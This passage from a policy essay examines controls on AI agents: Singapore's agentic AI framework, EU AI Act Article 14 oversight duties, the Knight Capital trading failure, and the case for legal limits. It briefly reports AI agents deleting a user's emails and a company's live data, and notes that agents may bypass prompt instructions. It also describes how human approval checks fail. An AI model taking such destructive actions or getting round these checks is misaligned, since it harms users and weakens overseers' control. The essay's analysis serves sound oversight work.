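Singapore launched the first version of its framework in January 2026. The digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), describes it as guidance to organisations. IMDA published version 1.5 in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies.

The framework divides risk into likelihood and impact, which correspond to $p$ and $L$. An agent's autonomy, the complexity of its task and its exposure to untrusted data affect the likelihood. Its access to sensitive data, the range of its actions and how easily those actions can be reversed affect the impact. IMDA points out that a change to a record may be hard to undo if it creates an obligation to somebody else, such as a contract or a sale.

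IMDA advises organisations to require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, including permanent deletions, payments and messages. It also advises requiring approval for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. If the person who should approve an action can't be reached, the system should refuse it.

IMDA also prefers fixed limits to prompt instructions, especially for riskier actions. In a case study on OpenClaw, the assistant that deleted Yue's emails, it recommends enforcing approvals through the system because an agent may bypass or "forget" a prompt. It also tells organisations to test their restrictions before deployment by attempting forbidden actions. Where fixed rules can't define a risk well, as with harmful content, it accepts that a model may be the most effective safeguard.

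In the framework's payroll example, the human resources director issues a credential before each monthly run that states which records the agent may use and the most it may transfer in total. That maximum is the sum of base salaries plus a margin. Separate hardware checks every action against the credential and keeps salaries and bank details away from the agent.

IMDA's advice on checking the reviewers is weaker. IMDA suggests tracking how often they reject or change an agent's actions, because a low rate may mean that they approve without reading. Planted test requests can distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones, which neither this rate nor Claude Code's 97 percent approval rate can do.

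### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

In the European Union, human oversight will be a legal duty for some systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text of the AI Act as amended in July 2026, developers must build high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
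- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border authorities.

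Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended use. National Law Review (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses, along with AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Gowling WLG, a law firm, notes a narrow exception for systems that don't materially affect decisions. It adds that under the Commission's draft guidelines, a company can't avoid the high-risk class by splitting a system into several agents. Arthur Cox, another law firm, says adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of that class either.

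An agent that screens job applicants would therefore probably have to meet Article 14. The coding agent at PocketOS probably would not, because the power to delete a company's live data doesn't by itself make a system high-risk.

The duties don't apply yet. The amendment moved the start date for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The European Commission gives August 2, 2028 as the start date for AI built into regulated products.

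Article 14 doesn't specify how much oversight is enough. It sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't require approval before irreversible actions. Someone could argue that a reviewer who misses 86 percent of dangerous commands doesn't provide effective oversight, but the article contains no test to settle this. Awareness of automation bias may not help much, since the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who had heard of security incidents were less careful with approvals.

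The stop button is more definite, but it has the same weakness as a rate cap. It might have saved many of Yue's emails, but not the PocketOS volume.

### Trading software and Knight Capital

Securities regulators have required hard limits on automated software for much longer. In November 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which covers brokers and dealers with direct access to exchanges. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), these firms must have controls reasonably designed to stop orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold, orders with a clearly erroneous price or size, and duplicate orders. Each firm must review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

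Knight Capital, a large US broker, showed what can happen without such controls. Its order router split customer orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In July 2012, a technician forgot to copy new code to one of the router's eight servers, so that server still contained a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. On August 1, a setting in the new orders activated that function. It had once used a counter to stop when the customer's order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function, so it kept sending orders.

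In about 45 minutes, the server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with unwanted shares worth about $3.5 billion, and had sold another $3.15 billion worth that it didn't own. It lost over $460 million. The trades also moved prices for other investors, by more than 10 percent in 37 stocks where Knight accounted for over half the trading volume.

People wrote Knight's software rather than training it, and an engineer who knew what was on each server could have predicted the failure. But a limit on a firm's total exposure doesn't depend on how the software chooses its orders, so it could restrain a learned trading model in the same way.

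Knight had a suitable limit of 2 million dollars on the account that collected the unwanted trades, but nothing connected that limit to the software that sent orders. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed 2 million dollars in about one second. Knight relied on people watching a monitor that didn't display the limits, raised no alarms and lagged when trading was heavy. While staff looked for the cause, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made those servers fail too.

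The loss averaged about 115 dollars per trade. With the earlier values for $p$, $d$ and $c$, no single trade would have justified asking a person to confirm it. An operator who applies the decision rule to one action at a time therefore also needs a cap on the total.

The market access rule did not prevent the loss, although it had applied in full since November 2011. Knight's staff had reviewed the firm's compliance mostly by listing existing controls and checking that they worked. They concluded that the firm complied, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied, and he didn't notice the error. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

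### Should the law require limits on agents?

The first objection to a mandate is its cost. Suppose a law required confirmation for every deletion, and a company's agents made 1,000 deletions a day, each risking a loss of 1,000 dollars. On the earlier figures, the company would spend 2,000 dollars a day on prompts to prevent 136 dollars in losses. European lawmakers have taken complaints about the AI Act's burden seriously. When the European Commission proposed amending the Act, it wrote that consultations had revealed difficulties that could jeopardise key provisions. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the final version also eased requirements for certain categories of business.

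This is a good argument against compulsory prompts for minor actions, but a weaker one against hard limits on major ones. Running a cap takes little effort, so the burden comes mainly from writing it, maintaining it and dealing with the legitimate actions it blocks. A law can also make operators take account of losses to other people, which they may otherwise ignore.

Critics can also point out that detailed rules go out of date quickly. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, and the first high-risk duties will apply three and a half years later. Singapore revised its guidance after four months, but voluntary guidance is much easier to change. Lawmakers can avoid some of this problem by requiring a result and leaving the numbers to each firm, as the SEC did when it told brokers to set their own thresholds. But firms can then misjudge what the law requires, as Knight's staff did. A law could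 reduce this risk by requiring a test, such as sending orders above the firm's threshold in a test system and showing that the software rejects them.

A third concern is that companies that delay deletions or block risky actions will lose customers to rivals whose agents never interrupt them. This may happen if caution is voluntary. A rule that binds all the companies removes the rivals' advantage, so within one market the concern supports a mandate. It counts against a mandate when the rivals operate where the rule doesn't apply.

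The SEC partly addressed this problem by regulating access to the market. Traders can use any software, but their orders have to go through a broker with the required controls. Lawmakers could do something similar for agents by placing duties on the services that carry out irreversible actions, such as banks and cloud hosts. A host like Railway could then apply the same delay to every deletion request, wherever the agent's developer was based. This would work less well for an agent with a shell on its user's own computer, because no outside service has to approve what it deletes there.
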